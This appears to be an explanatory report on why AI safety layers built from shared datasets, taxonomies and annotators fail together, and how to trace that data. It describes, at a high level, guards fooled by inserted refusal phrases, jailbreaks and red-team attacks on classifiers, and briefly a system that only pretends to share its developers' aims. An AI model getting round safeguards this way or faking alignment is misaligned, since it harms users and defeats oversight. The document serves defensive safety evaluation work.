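# Shared training data, harm labels and red-team data across AI safety layers

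## Why shared data can make several safeguards fail together

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to keep them from helping with harms such as crime, self-harm and harassment. No single safeguard does this reliably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by international experts, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report therefore suggests that some harms may call for "defence-in-depth", which means putting several imperfect safeguards, called safety layers, around one model.

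Using several safety layers helps when one layer stops what another lets through. This requires the layers to make different mistakes, which is less likely when they are built from the same data.

### The three kinds of layer and the data behind them

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects prompts, decides which are harmful, and pairs each with the response the model should give. Training then makes such responses more likely. The response used to be a flat refusal, but developers now use more varied responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to give a safe answer where possible. In OpenAI's experiments, this worked better than plain refusal training on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a language model, describes choosing among several kinds of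 response, such as giving a helpline number, refusing with a short explanation, or answering only the harmless part of a request. Here, "refusal training" covers all of these. NVIDIA chose the kind of response partly from the safety category already attached to the prompt, so if the category is wrong, the model can be trained to give the wrong response.

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a prompt or a response and labels it safe or unsafe, and often identifies the type of harm. It learns from labelled examples, which must include harmful responses. Well-trained models do not readily produce these, so for *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used an older model that complied with many harmful requests to write the responses. They then added 5,200 refusals written by a different model.

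A safety test measures a model's errors but doesn't block anything itself. Testers send the model prompts and count how often harmful content gets through (misses) and how often the model declines something harmless (false refusals). They need prompts that test for both errors and a judge, often another classifier, to rate the responses. The prompts can come from people trying to provoke bad behaviour, though OpenAI evaluated its safe-completion models on about 9,000 prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use.

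Without a definition of harm, nobody can say which prompts belong in the refusal set, what the guard model should flag, or what counts as a miss.

### What the layers share

Four inputs tend to turn up in more than one layer.

A hazard taxonomy is a list of harm categories and their definitions. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single set of safety policies that guided both the model's training and its evaluation. Taxonomies also resemble each other across companies. Ghosh and colleagues started theirs from the categories that overlapped with existing lists, including those of OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard and the industry consortium MLCommons, because this made evaluation simpler and more consistent.

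The annotator pool is the group of people who apply the taxonomy to actual cases. It can be as small as the twelve people who annotated all 34,248 samples in Aegis2.0. The annotators may be recruited and trained by a labelling vendor, a company that also answers their questions about difficult cases. Two teams that never meet can interpret the rules the same way if one vendor trained both, so the vendor deserves separate attention.

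A red-team corpus is a collection of prompts or conversations written to draw harmful output from a model. Developers reuse these collections. The prompts in Aegis2.0 came from four earlier collections, including a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, and NVIDIA then used prompts from Aegis2.0 for later language models.

Teams reuse data partly because labelling is expensive and licences limit the alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training portion of WildGuardMix, a large rival dataset, which restricts its commercial use. Reuse may also be a sensible choice for each team on its own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker even when the shared errors leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

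In one published case, every layer used the same dataset. NVIDIA offered its customers a "safety recipe" for open models, and NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, the packaged version, lists Aegis2.0 (later renamed Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2) among the datasets used. The held-out part of that dataset served as a safety test. The same model judged that test and was the recommended guard for the running system, but it was called Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 as the judge and Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Content Safety as the guard. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Content Safety* (2025) gives the second name as the model's former name and Aegis2.0 as its training data.

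NVIDIA reported that the recipe raised content safety from 88% to 94%. That figure also drew on an outside test, WildGuardTest, with its own judge, WildGuard. This is a real check, but it is less independent than it appears, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the language models that would label the responses in Aegis2.0 by picking the combination whose labels agreed best with WildGuard's. This doesn't make the 94% wrong, but it left few ways to detect a flaw common to the labels. NVIDIA has since deprecated the package, but the dataset is still in use. It supplied prompts for Nemotron 3 Super and training data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, a newer guard model.

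NVIDIA is the example here because it publishes its datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so we cannot infer from this case how common the arrangement is. It is not unique, though, because *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, used one dataset to train both a guard model and a second classifier that recognises refusals.

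### One wrong label in three layers

Suppose a developer's labelling guidelines, the written instructions for applying the taxonomy, describe privacy harm as the exposure of identity numbers, bank details and passwords. Annotators then see a prompt from a man who says his former partner has moved away and cut off contact. He asks how to work out her new address from the photographs she posts. The prompt involves none of the listed details, so they mark it safe, as they do every similar prompt. This is a systematic label error, and a model can learn it because it recurs on one kind of item. A model learns much less from random slips of attention, which might affect any item.

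In refusal training, the safe label marks the prompt as one to answer helpfully, so the model learns to explain how to find the woman.

The guard model is trained on the same prompts with the same label, so it learns to let them pass. It will probably pass the answers too. In Aegis2.0, annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and if their majority vote was "safe", both the prompt and the response got that label. Language models re-examined responses only when the vote was "unsafe". In a dataset built this way, a mistaken "safe" majority vote sets both labels and does not trigger a review.

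Developers often create a test by setting aside part of the dataset before training, as Ghosh and colleagues did with 1,984 samples. The test then includes some of these requests, also labeled safe, so helping with one counts as a correct answer, while refusing counts as a false refusal and lowers the model's score. If the judge is a classifier trained on the same labels, it will most likely approve the model's answer as well.

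The test therefore doesn't detect the error, because the model's answers agree with the labels. Holding data out does guard against a model that has only memorised its training examples, but the annotators' judgement is the same on both sides of the split. The error comes to light when somebody with a different idea of harm looks at the answers, such as an outside tester whose taxonomy includes stalking, or the woman herself.

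### What a second layer is worth

The usual argument for layering safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 10% of 1,000 harmful requests, and a guard model also misses 10% of harmful requests. The model lets 100 requests through. If the errors are independent, meaning that the guard does no worse on those 100 than on any others, it catches 90 of them and 10 remain, which is 1% of the original 1,000.

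If the guard misses exactly the requests that the model misses, all 100 get through and the second layer adds nothing. Real pairs of layers can fall anywhere between these two cases. Each layer's miss rate is 10% throughout, so the separate rates cannot show how much the errors overlap. The error correlation, φ, measures this overlap and is 0 when the errors are independent. Testing one layer alone cannot measure it. Google, for instance, ran its Gemma 4 safety tests without safety filters to see the model's own behaviour. This is a sensible way to measure the model, but it doesn't show whether a filter would have caught the model's errors.

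A shared labelling flaw distorts this calculation by making both layers miss the same requests and by hiding those misses from the developer's test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests are stalking requests, and both layers pass all 50. On the other 950, each layer misses 5%, independently of the other. About two of the 950 get past both layers, so roughly 52 of the 1,000 requests get through, or 5.2%. Each layer's true miss rate is close to 10%, so multiplying the two rates would predict about 1%. The developer's test does not count the 50 as harmful, so it puts each layer's miss rate at 5% and the joint rate at 0.25%, about a twentieth of the true figure.

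In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper from the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Dung and Mai (2026) apply the general argument to a wider set of methods. They note that when ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They then ask which of seven conditions would undermine each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability and a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

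Learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into how companies train models today. In Dung and Mai's table, these three techniques share almost all their failure conditions. The other techniques in the table have different weaknesses, but some cost much more to use.

Dung and Mai conclude from this that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The same reasoning applies to guard models. If a model misses 10% of harmful requests, adding a guard that independently misses 15% lowers the joint miss rate to 1.5%. A guard that misses only 8% leaves the joint rate at 8% if the model misses all of those requests too.

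The paper is a conceptual analysis that Dung and Mai call exploratory. The entries in their table are judgements drawn from the literature, and two techniques listed with the same weakness need not fail on the same request. They also exclude safety evaluations and monitoring, and they don't measure data sharing. They establish that the value of layering safeguards depends on how correlated their failures are, but not whether shared data causes that correlation.

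### Common-cause failure, and two things that resemble it

Engineers call the general problem common-cause failure. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines it as the failure of several items from a single cause when those items would otherwise be considered independent. A note to the definition adds that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded from operating experience and risk assessments of commercial power plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

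Safety layers may fail together because they share data or because they share a base model. Developers usually build a guard model by further training an existing language model. If the protected model descends from the same one, both may have inherited the same gaps, such as a poor grasp of some language or slang. Guards can also share a base model but not training data. Ghosh and colleagues built their guard from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta had done for Llama Guard 3, but they used different data and their guard scored higher overall. The data clearly made a difference, though overall scores do not show whether the two guards miss the same items.

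*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compared shared training data and shared base models more directly, testing whether systems that share either one end up failing the same people. On benchmarks for algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made the outcomes more alike. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how each system had been adapted from it. These systems were not safety layers, so the finding can only suggest how safety layers would behave, but it is still a reason to look at the data first.

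Some items are hard for any system. A student and a poisoner may ask how a toxin acts on the body in identical words. People disagree about such cases too; agreement among the Aegis2.0 annotators was about 74%. Two layers built by different companies from different data could both get these items wrong. Some joint misses will therefore remain whatever the dataset, and attributing them all to shared data overstates what new data can fix.

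## Tracing the data behind each layer

Attributing a joint miss to shared data requires knowing which data the layers share, and that information is usually scattered. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that evaluates datasets used to refine language models, describes the datasets' documentation as informal and inconsistent. A lineage register gathers the information into one table, where readers can see which sources the layers share.

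### Building the register

Tracing the data starts with a list of every safety layer, every safety test and every model that grades a test. Graders are included because they have training data too. Each item gets one row for every dataset it uses, and each row has eight fields. The table fills in these fields for the training data of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023).

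| Field | What to enter | Llama Guard's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | The hazard taxonomy and guidelines, with a version number | Llama Guard's own taxonomy of six harm categories |
| Prompt source | Who or what wrote the prompts, and any dataset they passed through | Opening messages from Anthropic's harmlessness data |
| Response generator | The model or people that wrote the responses | An internal version of Llama |
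| Label source | New labels, or labels taken from another dataset | New labels for prompts and responses |
| Vendor | The company that supplied the annotators, and its subcontractors | None (in-house work) |
| Annotator pool | The team that applied the labels | Meta's in-house red team |
| Labelling or grading model | Any model that assigned, checked or filtered labels | None (people assigned the labels) |
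| Date | When the labelling took place | By December 2023, the date of the paper |

Llama Guard's test set would get the same entries as its training set in all eight fields. Inan and colleagues randomly split 13,997 labelled examples 3:1 between training and testing, so the test can't reveal a mistake in the labelling. They also tested the model on two outside datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which other people had labelled using different definitions.

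The next step is to trace each source back to whoever wrote the text, or as far as the documentation allows. If the prompts came from an earlier dataset, that dataset and its own sources each get a row as well. *OpenDataArena* automates this with language-model agents that read the documentation and build a graph of which dataset came from which. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) applies a similar method to 83 starting datasets in maths, code, science and general subjects. It also records whether each dataset was made by copying its source, combining it with others, or having a model write new examples from it. Safety registers need the same distinction, which is hard to draw when the documentation describes a dataset only as "based on" another.

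The last step is to mark every ancestor that appears in two or more rows, one field at a time. Layers that share prompts may all lack examples of the same kinds of harm, while layers that share labels may have learned the same wrong answers. It also helps to note whether each entry is documented, inferred or unknown, because a blank field is not evidence that two layers are independent.

### A family tree of public safety datasets

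Five well-known safety datasets contain prompts that crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic. They are Llama Guard's data, BeaverTails from Peking University, NVIDIA's Aegis and Aegis2.0, and WildGuardMix, which researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI built for the WildGuard model.

Anthropic released two collections in 2022 that later papers do not always distinguish. One contains red-team conversations, and the other, HH-RLHF, records which of two responses a crowdworker preferred. The prompts in the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF also came from people trying to draw harmful answers from a model. Inan and colleagues describe their source as preference data, which sounds like HH-RLHF, but they cite the paper on the red-team conversations. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names the red-team collection in its main text and HH-RLHF in its licence note. The two Aegis papers name only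 HH-RLHF. The table therefore treats both collections as one ancestor.

| Dataset | Reused prompts | Responses | Reused labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2023) | Part of its 16,851 distinct prompts; the others come from a collection called Safety-Prompts | New, from Alpaca-7B | None; more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the data |
| Llama Guard (2023) | All 13,997 | New, from an internal Llama model | None; Meta's red team labelled the data |
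| Aegis (2024) | The prompts behind its 26,541 samples | New, from a Mistral model | None; 12 annotators labelled the data |
| WildGuardMix (2024) | Part of 9,491 human-written prompts | None for these prompts | Probably, for these prompts |
| Aegis2.0 (2025) | Part of its 34,248 samples; other prompts come from three further collections | New, from Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B | Possibly, from Aegis |

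The first three relabelled everything, so a wrong label in Anthropic's data would not have passed to them directly. It is less clear whether one could have passed directly to the last two.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes 7,361 harmless and 2,130 harmful prompts for WildGuardMix from existing human-written collections, including the first Aegis. These make up about 11% of the 86,759 training items. The paper mentions labelling the prompts taken from real chatbot users, but it presents the human-written prompts as existing safety data that needed no further filtering or audit. This suggests that the researchers kept any labels those prompts already had. HH-RLHF has only preferences between responses and no labels for harmful prompts, so a reviewer would still need to ask where the labels for its prompts came from.

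Aegis2.0 extends the first Aegis dataset, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) describe in *AEGIS*. Both papers report the same annotation figures: 12 annotators, at least three annotations per sample, 86,736 annotations in total and about 74% agreement. That total is too small for Aegis2.0, whose 34,248 samples would need at least 102,744 annotations, or 87,144 without the 5,200 refusals that a model wrote. It is large enough for the first Aegis, which needs at least 79,623. The figure was probably carried over from the first paper, and some of the human labels may have been too. If so, a guard trained on Aegis and a test taken from Aegis2.0 share labels, although their names and dates suggest two separate rounds of work. NVIDIA could settle this by publishing the date of each annotation.

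Relabeling also does not fill gaps in the prompts. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic had given its crowdworkers no explicit guidelines on what counted as harm. The prompts clustered around topics such as racist language, theft, drugs and pranks, and one cluster was not harmful at all. Any harm these crowdworkers did not think of is missing from every dataset that relies on their prompts. Self-harm, for example, accounts for under 1% of both Llama Guard's prompts (89 of 13,997) and the first Aegis (190 of about 26,000 samples). The shared source of the prompts is an obvious possible cause, though sampling and category definitions may also contribute. HH-RLHF also matters well beyond this family, since developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

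### Models that write, label and grade

Synthetic data, meaning text or labels that a model produced, can give different safety layers a common source that doesn't appear in any list of datasets. For example, the same model may write the prompts, label them and then grade the test.

For WildGuardMix, GPT-4 wrote harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, wrote complicated responses of the kind an early classifier had misjudged, and labelled responses from other models. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 sampled items. GPT-4 agreed with people on 92% of the prompt labels and 95% of the refusal labels, but on only 82% of the labels for whether a response was harmful. If the disagreements in the other 18% follow a pattern, a guard model trained on these labels can learn that pattern.

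WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies the dataset, contains only synthetic prompts, so it inherits none of Anthropic's prompts. Three people labelled each item, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the test and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the human labels. This process is much better than letting GPT-4 set the labels, but the recheck could not catch mistakes that GPT-4 and the majority shared.

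GPT-4's judgements may also have influenced Aegis2.0. WildGuard learned from GPT-4, and Ghosh and colleagues picked three models to label Aegis2.0's responses because those models agreed with WildGuard. They explain that WildGuard's licence stopped them from using its labels directly, so a search for copied labels would find nothing. The dependence is also circular, because WildGuard had trained on prompts from the first Aegis.

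The three labelling models were also closely related to the models that generated the responses. Two came from Mistral, whose 7B model generated most of the responses, and the third was a version of Gemma-2-27B, which generated the refusals. If models are more lenient towards text from their own family, a majority vote among these three might not correct for it.

Relabelling can give datasets that had separate labels a common source of labels. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, which decides which kind of harm in an answer needs correcting, trained on BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. The existing labels did not match the paper's six harm types, so the researchers used one guard model, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, to label all three datasets.

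The router reached F1 scores above 80%, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. Granite Guardian supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the scores show how closely the router agrees with Granite Guardian on three sets of text. They would be just as high if both models made the same mistakes. Two other models judged the corrected answers, which makes that part of the evaluation more independent.

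Sometimes this arrangement is deliberate. One experiment in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used two scoring models trained on the whole of BeaverTails to relabel a subset of 10,000 items and then grade the models trained on that subset. This is a fair way to compare training methods, because the scoring models define the goal and the experiment measures which method gets closest to it. It would not work as a safety test, because it could not show that the goal was wrong.

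### Labelling vendors and their annotators

Two datasets can have different owners, prompts and models and still rely on the same people to decide what is harmful. NVIDIA's account of its annotation work for Aegis2.0 shows how a team can come to share one interpretation of harm. Leads rechecked samples of each annotator's work and sent back corrections with explanations. They also held group training every two weeks, often using common disagreements as examples, and the team consulted a regularly updated question-and-answer sheet.

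This is sensible quality control, and the annotators were told not to look at one another's answers. But they all learned from the same leads. If the leads had judged the stalking request in the previous section safe, all three annotators would probably have marked it safe too, and the agreement figure would have looked excellent. A larger team does not solve this. BeaverTails had more than 70 crowdworkers, but a single quality-control department re-evaluated their annotations.

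Annotators who work for a labelling vendor can carry their habits and training materials from one customer to the next. The register should therefore record the vendor's name, the team lead, the version of the guidelines and question sheet, and any training material left over from an earlier project. Annotators' backgrounds also matter, as a later section explains.

Subcontracting makes the register's vendor field unreliable, because two vendors may pass their work to the same firm, and one team is then listed under two names. Comparing worker IDs will not reveal this if each vendor assigns its own. A developer can instead require its vendors to name their subcontractors and work sites, and have an auditor compare the lists confidentially.

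In-house labelling needs the same scrutiny. Inan and colleagues state that Llama Guard's data and labelling process were separate from Meta's red-teaming of its production models. However, they drew their annotators from the in-house red team, so the separate datasets can still reflect the same people's judgement.

### Where tracing goes wrong

Names often cause errors. Aegis2.0 and the guard trained on it have each had two names, so a reviewer who doesn't know both could count the same data twice, or mistake the guard for an independent check on its own output. The register should record every known name, the version and a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents). A checksum identifies exact copies but not derived datasets, such as the reasoning dataset made from Aegis2.0 that NVIDIA used to train Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B.

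Merged datasets can contain the same source twice. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for specialised fields, combined 30,007 prompts from Aegis2.0 with 42,537 from HH-RLHF, which is itself one of Aegis2.0's sources. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 and 6,427 prompts respectively, or 39% of the total. Some of the discarded prompts may have been repeats within a single collection, so the drop does not measure the overlap between the two, but it does show that a raw count is a poor measure of variety. A later section covers methods for matching the texts themselves.

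Outside tests can be relatives of the training data too. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a detector of harmful prompts on WildGuardMix and evaluated it on eight benchmarks. Three of these have links to the training data:

- Aegis, because WildGuardMix contains prompts from the first Aegis training set.
- WildJailbreak, because both datasets use the same method for disguising harmful requests.
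- XSTest, because its categories inspired some of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix.

This doesn't show that test items leaked into training, but it does make good results on these three benchmarks weaker evidence that the detector handles unfamiliar data than the benchmark names suggest. The comparison with existing guard models is harder to trace. The paper calls them only Guard A to Guard D, so readers can't check whether any of them was also trained on WildGuardMix.

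### When the data are undisclosed

Developers' reports often fill only some of the fields. Google's report on Gemma 4 helps fill the policy field, and OpenAI's paper on safe completions gives the prompt source for one test. A reviewer can't tell from these details who labelled the data or which vendor trained the labellers.

Guard models released for public use can be just as opaque. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Google trained ShieldGemma on a closed dataset. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are also undisclosed. The first Llama Guard is documented in detail, but later versions may have been trained on different data.

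A reviewer can first write "undisclosed" in the register and treat the field as possibly shared. The reviewer can then ask the developer narrow questions that it can answer without releasing any data. These could include whether the training set contained Aegis, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix or anything derived from them, which model labelled or filtered the examples, and whether the same vendor worked on the test. Even a confidential yes or no is useful, particularly if the developer lets an auditor verify it.

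The guard's behaviour can also offer clues about its training data. Feng and colleagues noticed that in two public training sets, a response to a harmful prompt was almost always labelled "harmless" if it contained refusal wording. They then added refusal phrases to harmful responses and checked whether guards changed their verdicts. Guards trained on the two datasets often did, but so did some guards whose training data is undisclosed.

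A behavioural match suggests shared data but does not identify the source. Many developers obtain safe responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that comply, so unrelated datasets can contain the same pattern. The absence of a known weakness is also weak evidence against sharing, since a developer may have corrected one flaw in a shared dataset and left the others. A match is a reason to question the developer further, but the register entry should stay "undisclosed" until the developer answers.

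## Checking what a shared hazard taxonomy leaves out

If the register shows that several layers follow one hazard taxonomy, a reviewer needs to find out what that taxonomy omits. Layers built from the same taxonomy will share its omissions even if their teams collect separate prompts and hire separate annotators.

### Why a gap does not lower the score

Suppose a taxonomy has no category for discrimination, and a user asks a chatbot to rank job applicants by how foreign their names sound. Nobody collected such prompts for refusal training, because the collection plan followed the taxonomy. The annotators who labelled the guard model's data had no category for these prompts, so they labelled any they saw "safe". The people who wrote the safety test had a quota of prompts for each category in the taxonomy, so there was no quota for discrimination.

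A test's overall miss rate is a weighted average, M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …, where m is the miss rate in one category and w is that category's share of the harmful test items. If a category has no items, its w is 0, so M is the same whether the layers miss every request in that category or none. Adding prompts to the existing categories doesn't change this.

A shared taxonomy can miss a harm in three ways. It may have no category for the harm, as with the job applicants. It may have a category whose name fits but whose definition is too narrow, as "privacy" was for the stalking request in the first section. Or it may put the harm under another heading with a different rule, or in a separate test that nobody runs.

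Sorting data into a new taxonomy can move much of it out of a test. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, combined four public datasets to test 14 guard models. They kept only items that fitted eight safety subcategories, which they defined under a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This left 79,331 of 127,341 items. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, shrank to 103. The researchers moved 132 requests about cybercrime and illegal activity to "security" and 65 about misinformation to "accountability", and they removed 100 about copyright. The framework still covers cybercrime under "security", but a developer who runs only this safety test gets no result for it.

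The same sorting left BeaverTails as the only source of suicide and self-harm items. The 14 guards did best in this category, detecting 78% of harmful items on average, but there was no second dataset to check BeaverTails' labels against.

### The MLCommons taxonomy and the tools that follow it

MLCommons wrote its taxonomy for a public safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes a first version with 13 hazard categories, only seven of which had tests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0, with 12 categories and 24,000 prompts. Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA, the first author of *AILuminate*, was also first author of both Aegis papers.

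Meta based the 11 categories of Llama Guard 2 on the MLCommons taxonomy. The model card for the next version, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists all 13 MLCommons hazards and adds a category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a model uses to run programs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the same 14 as the default categories for Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA's catalogue entry for that model also names MLCommons as the basis.

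| Tool | Categories | Difference from the 13 MLCommons hazards of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 11 | No defamation or elections |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Adds code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Adds code interpreter abuse; rewords some definitions |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 | Puts elections under specialised advice |

A reviewer who compared only the category names would miss that moving elections changed the rule for judging answers. Llama Guard 3 treats an answer about voting as unsafe if it is factually wrong. AILuminate's annotators ignore accuracy in this category and check whether the answer carries a disclaimer. An answer that gives the wrong polling date but suggests checking with an official source therefore violates Llama Guard's definition and passes AILuminate's, while one that gives the correct date with no disclaimer passes Llama Guard's and violates AILuminate's.

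The stalking request shows how a definition can be too narrow even in a careful taxonomy. Under AILuminate's privacy category, an answer is unacceptable if it contains sensitive, non-public information such as a home address. An answer that explains how to work out an address from photographs contains no such information, so it falls outside this definition. Annotators could still reject it under nonviolent crimes, but the examples there include intimidation and psychological abuse, not stalking, so the result depends on how each annotator reads the list.

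The 2024 version of the benchmark also used a guard model, Llama Guard, to classify the responses, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). A developer who used Llama Guard as its guard model would have had the same family of models in the product and in the test. QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4*, a page from a research institute in Qatar, describes a similar arrangement in another test, where Llama Guard 4 is the judge and its training data and the test follow the same taxonomy.

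AILuminate replaced the single judge with an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts it combines. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, NVIDIA's AegisGuard and Google's ShieldGemma for the ensemble, along with general-purpose models such as Llama and Mistral. MLCommons keeps the final selection confidential so that developers can't get a perfect grade by installing the evaluator in their own products. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer's guard is already among the judges. The register entry should therefore be "undisclosed".

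### Reasons for a common list, and its limits

MLCommons wanted a common language for companies, researchers and regulators to discuss minimum safety requirements, and a list simple enough for all of them to adopt. Meta's more practical reason for a common list is that each guard model follows its own policy and tends to do best on tests that match it, which makes guards hard to compare. A common list solves that problem, and a later section weighs the case for a single policy. But differences between lists also reveal missing categories, and a common list removes those differences.

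Safety classifiers can score very differently when the test uses a different list of harms. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score of 0.939 on Meta's internal English test, which uses the MLCommons taxonomy. Harsh and colleagues tested its successor, Llama Guard 4, on their own eight subcategories, and it detected only 33% of the harmful items. It detected about 81% in both violence and suicide and self-harm, which have counterparts in its taxonomy, but only 19% in harassment and 12% in profanity, which have none.

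Llama Guard 4 also found only about a third of the hate speech, even though its taxonomy includes hate, so missing categories can't be the whole explanation. Most of the benchmark came from a collection labelled by an automatic toxicity score, and Llama Guard 4 may use a stricter definition of hate. On Safety-Flag, a dataset described in a later section, guards also missed more harmful items outside their documented coverage than inside it.

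Ghosh, Luger and colleagues list social bias, inaccurate medical advice, environmental impact and expert attackers among the things AILuminate leaves out. They wrote the guidelines in American English, following US cultural norms, and held no public comment period. Organisations that apply the standard can also exclude sexual content or specialised advice where they consider it irrelevant, so two systems that both use the MLCommons taxonomy may not cover the same harms.

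Some gaps come from a test's format, so adding a category would not close them. Bias often shows only when two answers are compared, for example when a model encourages a boy but discourages a girl who asks the same question. AILuminate judges each answer alone, so both answers could pass. To address this, MLCommons is working on pairs of prompts that differ only in gender.

MLCommons compared its taxonomy with seventeen others and found largely the same coverage, according to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*. This is some reassurance that MLCommons didn't overlook a harm that everyone else had listed. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because taxonomies borrow from one another, as Aegis2.0's did.

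### One policy text, several sets of data

Some developers now write a policy and have a language model generate training data from it. A hazard the policy omits can then be missing from all of that data.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes prompts and responses for the kinds of content on the list. Further steps translate and rephrase them and add known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards). Anthropic used this data to train one classifier to read users' prompts and another to check the answer as the model produces it. The two classifiers therefore share a policy and a method of generating training data.

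Anthropic then invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. This is good evidence of how hard the classifiers were to get round on the topics Anthropic had chosen, but it provides little evidence about topics missing from the constitution, because Anthropic also chose the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation, and lightweight detectors that use the protected model's internal activity. These may catch disguises that the older classifiers missed, but they don't help find harms missing from the policy.

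OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) uses a written policy for refusal training. It applies to reasoning models, which work through a request in text before they answer. The process has four steps:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the safety policy for that prompt's category, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.
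3. OpenAI trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself.
4. The judge scores new answers against the policy during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

Here the writer of the examples, the filter and the source of the reward all use the same policy and depend on the category label attached to each prompt. If that label is wrong, the model may reason from the wrong rules, and the judge may approve the result because it relies on the same label. The process does not produce a separate guard model, so a guard with a different policy could still catch the error. OpenAI also used outside tests, including StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden prompts with its own categories.

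Gaps are easier to close in both designs than in older datasets. A developer can add a paragraph to the policy and generate new examples, whereas a hand-labelled dataset would need new prompts and another round of annotation. Reviewers can also check the policy itself for omissions, if the developer shows it to them.

### Running a coverage check

A coverage check compares the developer's taxonomy with other lists and with harms that have actually occurred. It takes five steps.

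1. Choose at least one taxonomy with a different origin. Comparing Llama Guard 3 with AILuminate would mostly confirm what they share, so a list drawn from incidents or from laws is more useful.
2. Have two people separately match the categories in both directions, using the full definitions and examples. They should record each match as full, partial or absent, and note where the rule differs.
3. Sort real incidents into the developer's taxonomy. Sorters need a "none of these" option, or they will force awkward cases into the nearest category.
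4. Count the training prompts, guard labels and test items for every partial or absent match.
5. Run a few prompts from each gap through the layers, and have someone judge the answers without using the developer's taxonomy.

The third step is easy to skip. AILuminate's published list of possible failures records that MLCommons did not compare its prompts with prompts from a system in real use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces that list to problems in the 2024 benchmark that could have given people a false sense of safety.

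#### Incidents: RealHarm

In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues provide a ready-made set of incidents. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 for which they had all or much of the conversation. They then wrote a safe version of each conversation and derived ten hazard categories from what they found.

What a hazard list covers depends on where the list came from. Four of those ten categories have no real counterpart among AILuminate's twelve: conversations that lose their thread, unsettling behaviour, conduct that damages a brand, and users who push a chatbot into breaking its operator's rules. A fifth, misinformation, overlaps mainly with defamation, yet it was the most common hazard and accounted for more than a third of the incidents. Some of these don't need to be in a safety taxonomy. A chatbot that forgets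 the question is a poor product, and a developer can reasonably leave that problem to another team. The developer should record that decision, though, so that nobody later assumes a safety test covered the problem.

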